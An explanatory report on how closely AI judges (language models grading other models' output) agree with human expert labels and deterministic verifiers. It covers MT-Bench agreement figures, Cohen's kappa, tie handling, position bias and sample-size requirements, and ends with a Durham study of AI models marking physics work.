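# How well AI judges agree with expert labels and verified answers

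## What is an AI judge, and what is it checked against?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions and write prose or code. An AI judge is a language model used to grade such output, usually from another model. Developers use AI judges to compare models, label training data and screen what a product tells its users. The grades are useful only to the extent that they match a label people have better reason to trust. That label is called ground truth, and it comes either from people or from a program that checks the answer.

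Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an example of an AI judge at work in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The question asks for the total price of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Chatbot A answered $115 and chatbot B answered $295. The researchers gave the question and both answers to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with written instructions called the judging prompt. They told it to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its view briefly, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. GPT-4 correctly set out the sum as 100 plus 90 plus 90, but gave the total as $295 instead of $280 and chose B.

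The correct total is $280. GPT-4 got that right when the researchers asked it the question on its own, so seeing the wrong answer seems to have caused its arithmetic mistake. Its choice of B is defensible, since $295 is at least close, but its explanation wrongly called $295 correct. Anyone who recorded only the choice would not see that mistake.

### Forms of judging

In the bookstore example, the judge made a pairwise comparison, meaning it chose the better of two answers. The drawback of this method is that the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so 6 models need 15 and 20 models need 190. The number doubles if the judge is shown each pair in both orders, which is the usual guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position.

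Single-answer grading avoids that growth because the judge scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift if the judge model changes. Their data support the first concern. When they converted GPT-4's scores into comparisons, the results matched GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on the same answers 97% of the time where neither method gave a tie, but only 70% of the time with ties included.

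Either form can include a reference answer, which is a correct or exemplary answer for the judge to compare against. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. GPT-4 had written the references itself before it saw the chatbots' answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter version for quiz questions, in which the judge saw the accepted answers and could reply only "correct" or "incorrect".

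A rubric splits the grade into a written list of criteria, often with points. For an answer about chest pain, one criterion might add five points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, and another might subtract three for naming a wrong dose. The judge marks which criteria apply, and a program adds up the points. Anyone checking the score can then see where the answer lost points. Somebody has to write the list, though, and an answer loses no points for an error that the list doesn't cover.

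### Why people use AI judges

The most obvious reason to use an AI judge is that no program can grade most free text. Thakur and colleagues tried two simple programs on quiz questions. One, exact match, passes a response only if it is identical to an accepted answer, so "It was Marie Curie" fails against "Marie Curie". It agreed with human graders 26 percentage points less often than the graders agreed with each other. The other program looks for the accepted answer anywhere in the response, so it passes "It was Marie Curie" but would also pass "not Marie Curie but her daughter". Both programs need an answer written in advance, and some tasks have none, such as the travel blog post about Hawaii that Zheng and colleagues asked for.

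People can grade a blog post, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues (2023) paid their graders $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 AI judges, ranging from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. If a question, two answers and the prompt come to 2,000 tokens, the most expensive judge reads them for one cent. AI judges are also much faster. Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 graders, while Norman and colleagues collected some 541,000 AI judgments in five weeks.

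Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% used one, while 43% used human graders. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that researchers once praised Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for its price and scale, as they now praise AI judges, and that the quality of its data later declined.

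### Three kinds of ground truth

The cheapest human label is crowd preference. On Chatbot Arena, a public website built by Zheng and colleagues, visitors type any question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. These votes show which answers people like when they read them, on whatever questions they ask, and that may be what a company needs to know if it wants a pleasant chatbot. The votes are weaker evidence about truth, because visitors often do not know the answers to their own questions.

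*Search Arena* (2025), which covers a similar platform for models that search the web and cite what they find, shows how agreement with preferences can differ from agreement with facts. It reports a statistical model of how different citations affect the vote. Citations that supported the claim raised an answer's standing, with a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much, with a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. An AI judge that reproduced these votes perfectly would therefore reward irrelevant citations too, and a judge that checked the citations and marked down the bad ones would agree with the votes less.

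On *SciArena* (2025), where the questions concern scientific literature, voters instead favoured citations that were relevant and matched the claim. Their preference for longer answers was less than half as strong as on *Search Arena* (0.14 against 0.33). It is hard to tell whether the voters or the questions explain the difference, since the two platforms differ in both. The problem also extends beyond citations. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors, that people prefer assertive answers, and that assertiveness distorts how they mark errors.

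Expert labels come from people trained to spot mistakes, such as a doctor reading a discharge summary or a lawyer reading an argument. Experts can settle questions that neither a crowd nor a program can, such as whether a summary has left out the finding that matters. But experts disagree, so their labels need a human baseline, a measure of how closely qualified people agree with one another on the same items. Labels also depend on the instructions graders receive. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a long record of human grading in which researchers left criteria undefined and graders supplied their own meanings. Who counts as an expert also varies. The 58 graders in the 2023 study counted as experts because they were mostly graduate students and more skilled than the average online worker.

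A deterministic verifier is a program that gives the same verdict each time. Unit tests run a piece of code and compare the results with the expected ones, an answer matcher compares a final number with the right number, and a proof checker checks a formal proof line by line. A polished style does not affect their verdicts, which are exact but narrow. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and a proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Verifiers also let researchers test AI judges on facts instead of taste, as *JudgeBench* (2024) does with pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness.

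### The 2023 study and "over 80% agreement"

Zheng and colleagues objected that most benchmarks at the time required short, checkable answers, and that scores hardly differed between a chat model that users liked and the raw model it was built from. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open questions in eight categories, including writing and maths, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, ranging from LLaMA-13B, a raw model from Meta, to GPT-4. The 58 graders compared answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged the pairs too, in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

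They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the opening questions the results were these:

| Who is compared | Without ties | With ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random graders | 50% | 33% |

The follow-up questions gave nearly the same figures. On a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time, excluding ties. Later work relies on the summary of these results in the paper's abstract, which says that GPT-4 reached over 80% agreement, the same level that people reach with each other.

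The finding is real, and judges from 2026 still score in the same range on MT-Bench, but several features of the study's design make agreement look higher. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Many of the remaining pairs were easy to judge because the six models differed so much in quality. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

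The human figure is also a lower bar than it sounds, as the researchers explain. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people and scores 2/3, which looks better than the humans only because the judge sided with the majority. The fairer ceiling is how often a single person agrees with the majority vote, which was 90% on the opening questions without ties, compared with 85% for GPT-4.

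MT-Bench's human graders chose the better answer overall, and the researchers list as a limitation that this combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in one verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a predictor that reads only the surface form of the answers reproduces 67.4% of the human votes. Surface form may correlate with quality to some extent, so this doesn't make the votes worthless, but it does mean that a judge can reach a good part of its agreement with them without following the content.

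When a grader's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the grader GPT-4's explanation. Graders called it reasonable in 75% of cases and said they would change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things the graders had missed, or its explanations may have been persuasive because they were fluent, as the one for $295 might have been.

This one figure became the standard justification mostly because it fitted an argument that the field already accepted. Human judgment was the gold standard for free text, and GPT-4 matched it about as well as another human would, so GPT-4 could stand in for the human. Chehbouni and colleagues identify this as an appeal to convergent validity, the idea that a new measure is sound if it correlates with an established one. The appeal fails if the established measure is unsound, or if the two measure different things under the same name. Their example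 is SummEval, a popular set of human-graded summaries. Its graders scored fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries side by side. Of three teams that later tested AI judges on it, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another wrote its own, and the teams' scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

Researchers also applied the figure to settings that the evidence didn't cover. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) argues from measurement theory that validity applies to an interpretation of the scores in a particular setting. Yet researchers often assume that earlier studies have validated a judge permanently. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, only 254 of the 679 papers that used an AI judge (37%) reported a comparison with human grades.

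### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same item again, and valid if its verdict tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link unreliability to random error, which shrinks as one averages over more runs, and invalidity to systematic error, which averaging doesn't reduce.

A judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still badly biased, since one that always picked the first answer would agree with itself every time. Norman and colleagues ran each item several times and found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, the highest of the judges they tested for consistency. The same model had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. One of the two positions won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge shown every pair in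 both orders. The consistency score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had turned off the random variation in the models' output.

Agreement among several AI judges is no safer as evidence that their scores are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three AI judges and three human annotators scored how comprehensive a piece of legal reasoning was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.41 among the AI judges and only 0.09 among the humans. Yet each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, between 0.16 and 0.33. Because the humans agreed so little, their average is an unreliable standard, and even an excellent judge might correlate poorly with it. The result therefore does not prove the AI judges wrong, but it does show that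 their agreement with one another can't be taken as a sign that they were right.

Chen and colleagues turn the distinction into a test with two numbers. S is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should not change it, such as reordering an item's clauses. R is the probability that the judge changes its verdict after a small edit that should change it, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. A plain average would give 0.5 both to a judge that grades everything the same (S = 1, R = 0) and to one that changes its verdict after every edit (S = 0, R = 1), so the researchers insist on reporting both numbers. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits and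 changed it after 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer.

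## How is agreement measured, and why do the numbers differ so much?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge gives the same label as the ground truth. Raw agreement can be high even when the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. If 90% of the answers in a test set deserve to pass, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the ground truth 90% of the time.

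Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach if each gave out labels at random, in their usual proportions:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of the two graders' shares for each label, summed over all labels. The judge above gives "pass" 100% of the time and the correct label is "pass" 90% of the time, so C = 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, as it should be for a judge that gives every item the same label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a negative kappa means that the graders agree less often than expected by chance.

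*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If two graders work independently and each gives the same one of two labels to 95% of the items, they will agree on 90.5% of the items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Real data can come close to this. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests AI judges on records of models calling software tools, one comparison between judges had 92.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.559, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement.

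Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) lists its bands as fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). These labels are only a convention, and a judge's kappa can move by more than one band when only the test set changes.

### Which mistakes the judge makes

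Neither number shows which way a judge errs. For that one needs the full table of verdicts, and a legal study has a good one. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions about South Korean fire-safety rules, with official answers from the country's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote its own answers. GPT-4o also served as the judge, comparing each answer with the official one and marking it correct or incorrect. Two of the researchers then graded the answers themselves, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. The results, as percentages of all answers, were:

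| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

Raw agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. The judge called 62.1% of the answers correct and the people called 72.0% correct, so C = 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

The disagreements are very lopsided. Of the 11.7% of answers on which judge and people differed, 10.8 points were false rejections, where the judge failed an answer that people accepted. Only 0.9 points were false acceptances. Three further measures separate these errors:

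| Measure | Question | Result here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Of the answers the judge passed, how many were right? | 61.2 / 62.1 = 98.6% |
| Recall | Of the right answers, how many did the judge pass? | 61.2 / 72.0 = 85.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | How well does the judge do if right and wrong answers count equally? | 90.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (85.0%) and the share of wrong answers that the judge marked wrong (27.1 / 28.0 = 96.8%).

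How good this judge is depends on what it is used for. It works well for publishing only the answers it passes, since only about one in 70 of those is wrong. But it underestimates GPT-4o's accuracy by ten percentage points. And if a lawyer were asked to rewrite every answer it failed, 28% of those answers would need no correction.

Chae and colleagues traced many of the false rejections to short official answers. The judge treated these as complete and marked down responses that gave more detail. The false acceptances tended to be generic answers that left out something essential, such as the Ministry of National Defense. Because GPT-4o is an old model, these percentages are weak evidence about current judges, but short official answers could cause false rejections by newer judges too.

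Kappa also depends on how many of the answers are right in the first place. Suppose that this judge kept exactly the same error rates, failing 15% of right answers and passing 3.2% of wrong ones, and that only the mix of answers changed:

| Right answers in the test set | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.82 | 90.9% |
| 72% (as in the study) | 88.3% | 0.74 | 90.9% |
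| 95% | 85.6% | 0.35 | 90.9% |

The same judge's kappa falls from "almost perfect" to "fair" because the model it grades has improved. Comparing kappas from different test sets is therefore risky, and a low kappa may come from a lopsided sample rather than a poor judge.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, ran into this problem with human annotators. Their two annotators agreed on 92.0% of 200 pairs, and on 183 of the pairs both said that the answers were equivalent. If the 16 disagreements split evenly between the annotators, kappa would be only about 0.07. The researchers therefore reported other statistics, including prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is 2A − 1 and comes to 0.84 here. But this version would again give a high score, 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, to the judge that passes everything. Balanced accuracy gives that judge 50%, the same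 as random guessing, so it is probably the best single number for pass-or-fail verdicts, though it treats the two kinds of error as equally serious. The four-cell table is more informative than any of these statistics.

### Marks and rankings

Counting exact matches is too crude for a judge that gives marks, because a mark can be nearly right. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's marks and the trusted ones. Spearman's rho, the usual rank correlation, measures how closely the judge's ordering of the work matches the order given by the trusted marks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse.

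Quadratic weighted kappa squares the distance between two marks, so an error of three marks counts nine times as much as an error of one. It then divides the total of these squares by the total expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, use it alongside rho because uniformly harsh marking lowers weighted kappa but not rho.

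The same team, from Durham University, has an example of how far these measures can come apart. Five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks. A grader gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average is right, the spread is right, and a chart of the marks would look identical to the correct one, yet the worst essay has come top. Adding two more imaginary graders shows what each measure picks up:

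| Grader | Marks given | Mean absolute error | Spearman's rho | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverses the order | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Gives everyone 16 | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.4 | undefined | 0 |
| Takes three marks off everyone | 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.64 |

The grader who gives every essay the same mark has the lowest error but is useless for telling good essays from bad. The harsh grader is nearly perfect once three marks are added to each score. Low average error can therefore be a sign that a judge has learned where marks usually fall. In the Durham data, AI judges that were shown sample essays moved close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays hardly matched the human ranking.

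Han and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake, relying on correlation alone. They describe a judge that consistently scores lower than people do, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 54 judges they tested on answers to factual questions, 36 reached their correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A consistently harsh judge could still be used to rank ten models, but not to select summaries for a hospital that accepts those scoring at least 8 out of 10, because its low scores would effectively raise the pass mark.

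### Why one judge scores both 85% and 0.51

The largest comparison of these measures is the 2026 study by Norman and colleagues, which covered 21 judges from nine providers. The newest judges were the leading models of spring 2026, so later models may do better. Each judge graded 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the set of open questions with human votes described earlier, 350 pairs from *JudgeBench*, and 2,981 from RewardBench, a collection of pairs with one preferred and one rejected answer. The researchers used one set of runs to measure agreement, a second on the same items to test consistency, and a third to look for bias. To keep the results comparable, they switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many of these models do before answering, or limited it where they could not switch it off, so the results may understate what the judges can do with reasoning on.

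On MT-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and its raw agreement was 84.9%. Every other judge had a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa, averaging 38.6 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest raw agreement, 85.1%, but ranked fourth by kappa.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (A, B or tie), so they put chance agreement at about 1/3 and say that a raw agreement of 80 to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But with chance agreement at 1/3, a raw agreement of 84.9% gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77. Even with only two balanced labels, where chance agreement is 0.5, kappa is 0.70. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to bring kappa down to 0.511, and that would require one label to dominate. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement,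 but balance keeps it low.

RewardBench serves as a check because it has no ties and the researchers randomized whether the preferred answer came first or second. Gemini's raw agreement there was 95.6%, which should give a kappa of 0.91 with two balanced labels, and the published kappa is 0.898. Chance correction therefore explains nearly all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on RewardBench, so something else must contribute to the gap on MT-Bench.

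The likely cause is the treatment of ties. When calculating raw agreement, Norman and colleagues followed the 2023 study and left out every item that people had called a tie. They appear to have kept those items for kappa, so the two numbers are based on different sets of items.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides data to test this. In the MT-Bench labels it used, people voted 432 times for A, 410 for B and 357 for a tie, so they called a tie about 30% of the time. Its 21 AI judges did so only 6.7% of the time. Suppose a judge with that tie rate matches people on 84.9% of the items that have a human winner. Those matches make up 59.6% of all items. If the judge's ties all fall on items that people also called ties, total agreement rises by 6.7 points to 66.3%. If they fall at random, it rises by only 2 points, to 61.6%. Chance agreement is about 35% in either case, so kappa is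 between 0.41 and 0.48.

Thirteen of the 21 published kappas lie inside that range, and the rest are not far outside it. To score 0.511, Gemini would have to call ties somewhat more often than the average judge. The estimate isn't conclusive because it uses the share of ties from a different sample of MT-Bench, but the fit is close enough that ties probably explain most of the gap that chance correction doesn't. Chance correction with two labels accounts for about 15 of the 34 points between Gemini's two scores, and ties account for roughly the other 19.

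In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement between GPT-4 and people with ties included. That is a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is 1/3, about the same as for the 2026 judges. The 63% agreement between two people is a kappa of about 0.45. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but works with any number of graders and can give partial credit for near misses. On MT-Bench items with at least two human votes, people reached 82.7% accuracy but an alpha of only 0.478.

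The old claim that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other still holds after correcting for chance agreement, so a kappa of 0.5 on MT-Bench doesn't show that the judges are much worse than people. The claim sounds less impressive then, because people agree only moderately on which answer is better, and often see no difference where the judge picks a winner.

### Ties and the choice of items

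How much it matters that ties are left out depends on what the judge is used for. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that ties on Chatbot Arena are most common between models of similar quality, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among the closest pairs. Leaving ties out therefore removes many of the hardest comparisons, which are often the ones a developer cares about when deciding whether a new version is an improvement.

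A tie can also mean several things. Zhao and colleagues distinguish ties between equivalent answers, ties on borderline pairs where people are unsure too, and ties on pairs where people see a clear difference. The last kind is a failure, but a plain count of ties would combine all three. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, reports how often each judge calls a tie because tie rates affect both raw agreement and kappa.

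Some judges produce scores instead of verdicts, so the researcher must decide how small a difference counts as a tie. In *ReFigBench* (2026), models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and an automated judge scores the results. People gave a clear preference in 2,990 of 4,270 annotations, and the judge agreed with 72.4% of those preferences. Agreement was 87.0% when the two scores were more than ten points apart, but only 46.7%, close to chance, when they were less than two points apart. *ReFigBench* therefore recommends treating gaps under two points as ties. The agreement reported for the same judge can vary this much depending on which score gaps are included.

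Scoring judges only on items where human graders agree has a similar effect. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 of 1,814 items on which all the human graders agreed. This is a sensible way to get cleaner labels, but it leaves out the items that people found hard, so the score cannot fairly be compared with one from a full set.

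### Position bias and repeatability

A judge can also disagree with itself. In the order-swap test, the judge sees the same two answers twice, in reverse order the second time. If it prefers the same answer both times, the order didn't change its verdict. If it picks whichever answer is shown first both times, or whichever is shown second, its verdict came from the position.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers and had AI judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose the first answer both times in 75.0% of cases. This was partly a preference for a name, since the share fell to 11.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt.

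Newer judges do much better, though on easier material. In the 21-judge study, Norman and colleagues measured how often 17 of the judges changed their verdict after a swap. On MT-Bench, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. Many of these pairs had an obvious winner, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the median rate nearly doubled, from about 9% to 17%.

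The model behind *DIAL* helps to explain why close pairs suffer most. Cai and colleagues assume that each answer has a quality score s, and that each judge adds a fixed bonus b to whichever answer comes first. If answer i comes first, the probability p that it beats answer j follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + b

If i comes second, the formula subtracts b instead. If b = 0.5 and the two answers are equally good, i wins 62% of the time when shown first and 38% when shown second. If i is better by 3, it wins 97% of the time when shown first and 92% when shown second. A benchmark with many unequal pairs can therefore hide a bias that would decide many verdicts between two good models.

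Norman and colleagues also calculated a position-bias score, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts won by one position. This score can be low even when many verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a score of 0.004, meaning almost no overall preference for either position, but it changed its verdict on 9.5% of pairs when the order was reversed.

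Scores varied widely even within one model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score, 0.002, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013. Bigger or newer models did not always score higher.

Qwen 3 8B had the highest bias score, 0.192, although its repeated verdicts matched its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time. The size of its bias is less certain than its rank. The earlier figure of 69% for its favoured position follows from the score's definition. But a judge that seldom calls a tie would have to change its verdict on at least 38% of pairs to reach that figure, and the reported rate is half that. The score may instead be the net share of changed verdicts, in which case the favoured position won about 60% of the time. Under either reading, Qwen has the worst result on MT-Bench by both measures.

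Repeatability that high also depends on turning off the randomness in a model's output. Haldar and Hockenmaier left it on and ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items.

Turning off randomness would have made the judges look more reliable without making them more accurate. On a test of whether summaries matched their articles, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was 79.2% with randomness off and averaged 79.4% with it on. A majority vote over three runs with randomness on reached 80.6%. The gain is small, but the other two judges showed the same pattern.

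Counting a changed verdict as a tie, as the 2023 study did, creates extra ties, which affect agreement in the same way as before. Zheng and colleagues also suggested assigning positions at random. This takes half as many judgments, and the position bias evens out over many comparisons, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. Neither remedy ensures that a judge agrees with people about quality, because a judge with no position bias may still prefer different answers.

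### How many labelled items a test needs

An agreement figure from a small sample may be off by several points through luck alone. For a random sample, the number of labelled items n needed for a margin of error m, at the usual 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the agreement one expects to find. For an expected agreement of 85% and a margin of 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or 196 items. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many, 784.

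The formula assumes that items are independent. *ReFigBench* has many annotations of the same figure, so it estimates its margin by resampling whole tasks. This gives a range of 70.7% to 74.1%, slightly wider than the formula's 70.8% to 74.0%. The correction could be larger for MT-Bench, where the 2,391 comparisons all come from 80 questions. Even without it, the margin on each judge's raw agreement there is about 1.7 points, and the top eight of the 21 judges lie within 1.5 points of each other, so their order in the published table means little. Because all the judges graded the same items, comparing them item by item could separate some of them.

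The number of human judgments needed to tell which of two models is better also depends on how ties are counted. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* looks at a pair of models closer in quality than 90% of pairs on Chatbot Arena. If ties are left out, 186 judgments would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Splitting each tie evenly between the two models raises that number to 300, and counting every tie against the first model raises it to 385.

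The 196 items above are also too few to measure rare errors. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the sample contains only about 20 wrong answers, and the false acceptance rate can be estimated only from those. A judge that accepted 4 of the 20 would have an estimated rate of 20%, with a plausible range from 8% to 42%. Reaching a margin of error of 5 percentage points would take about 246 wrong answers, or about 2,460 randomly chosen items. A study can use fewer items by deliberately collecting extra wrong answers, but it should then report the error rates for right and wrong answers separately, because raw agreement and kappa would reflect the artificial mix.

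## How closely do judges match human experts?

Measures of agreement treat the human label as correct, but experts often disagree with each other, which limits how high any judge can score. Suppose two doctors grade the same discharge summaries as pass or fail and agree on 70% of them. On the other 30%, a judge has to contradict one of the doctors, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 85%. A judge that scores 80% is then close to the limit. If the doctors agreed on 98% of the summaries, the limit would be 99%, and 80% would be a poor score.

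Researchers often handle disagreement among experts by averaging their marks. This works when the experts share a view of quality and differ mainly by chance, because averaging cancels some of the chance differences. When the experts have almost no shared view, the averages are all close to the same mark, and a judge can nearly match them by giving everything that mark.

### The Durham physics study

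Yeadon and colleagues tested both kinds of task. They had five leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) mark four sets of physics work. The models had to reply with only a mark, without reasoning first, so the results may understate what they can do. The table shows each model's rank correlations with the human marks.

| Work marked | Human marks used for comparison | Agreement among people | Judges' rank correlation |
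| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 771 university exam questions, no solution shown | One question setter each | Not measured | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 school and textbook questions, no solution shown | Majority of three markers | Unanimous on 77% of questions | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same questions, correct solution shown | As above | As above | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| 55 essay scripts, no marking guide | Average of five markers | Rank correlation of 0.054 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
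| 1,400 plots | Three markers | Rank correlation of about 0.8 | 0.84 to 0.91 |

GPT-3.5 wrote all the textbook and school answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the exam answers, because the researchers could not use real student scripts. Old models make different mistakes from students, and the researchers treat these results as an upper limit on what a physics department should expect. The essays came from both students and AI, and they suggest that AI judges don't go easy on AI writing. People gave the two groups almost identical average marks (66.2 and 66.4), while the judges marked the AI essays lower.

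On the exams, the judges' average error was 20 to 25% of the available marks. It is hard to say how good a correlation of 0.69 is here, because only one person marked each answer and we don't know how closely a second physicist would have agreed with them.

The school and textbook questions have a more reliable human baseline. Seeing the correct solution reduced the judges' average error from 9–19% of the available marks to 7–11%. The human markers, who had also seen the solution, differed from the majority mark by 5% on average. This slightly understates their error, because each marker's own vote counted towards the majority.

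Showing the models the solution helped with only one kind of mistake. Yeadon and colleagues looked at answers on which all five models contradicted the human graders. Without a solution, the models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. One such answer put the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool at about 4.2 million newtons, when the correct figure was 28 million, because it left out the pressure of the air above the water. With the solution shown, only two of these errors remained. But the number of answers that all five models marked wrong and people gave full marks rose from 9 to 12. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The solution gave 9.4 yards without specifying how much rounding to allow, and the models rejected 9.361.

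The researchers then had DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt the solutions, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying the answer by ten. The judges' average error rose to between 22% and 38% of the available marks, higher than when they had no solution. In five cases, all on questions worth several marks, every model gave zero to an answer that people had marked fully correct. The judges' rankings were less affected, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.74.

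Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the solution instead of checking the physics. This is less certain because the researchers told the models to mark by comparing each answer with the solution and to be strict. A human assistant with the same instructions and a faulty answer key might have done the same. The experiment shows that mistakes in an answer key carry over into the marks, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models could have caught those mistakes if asked to.

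### When the markers themselves disagree

Each essay script consisted of five short essays, of about 300 words each, on topics such as the debate between Kuhn and Popper. Five people with experience of the course marked every script, and their marks correlated at only 0.054 with one another on average. That sets a low ceiling for the judges. If k markers have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of their average mark is approximately

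kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 5 and r = 0.054, the reliability of the average is 0.22. Even a judge that ranked the scripts perfectly could be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.47 with that average, which is the square root of the reliability. With only 55 scripts, each judge's correlation also has a margin of error of about ±0.26. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models can't judge essays, because the human marks are such an unreliable measure of which essays were better.

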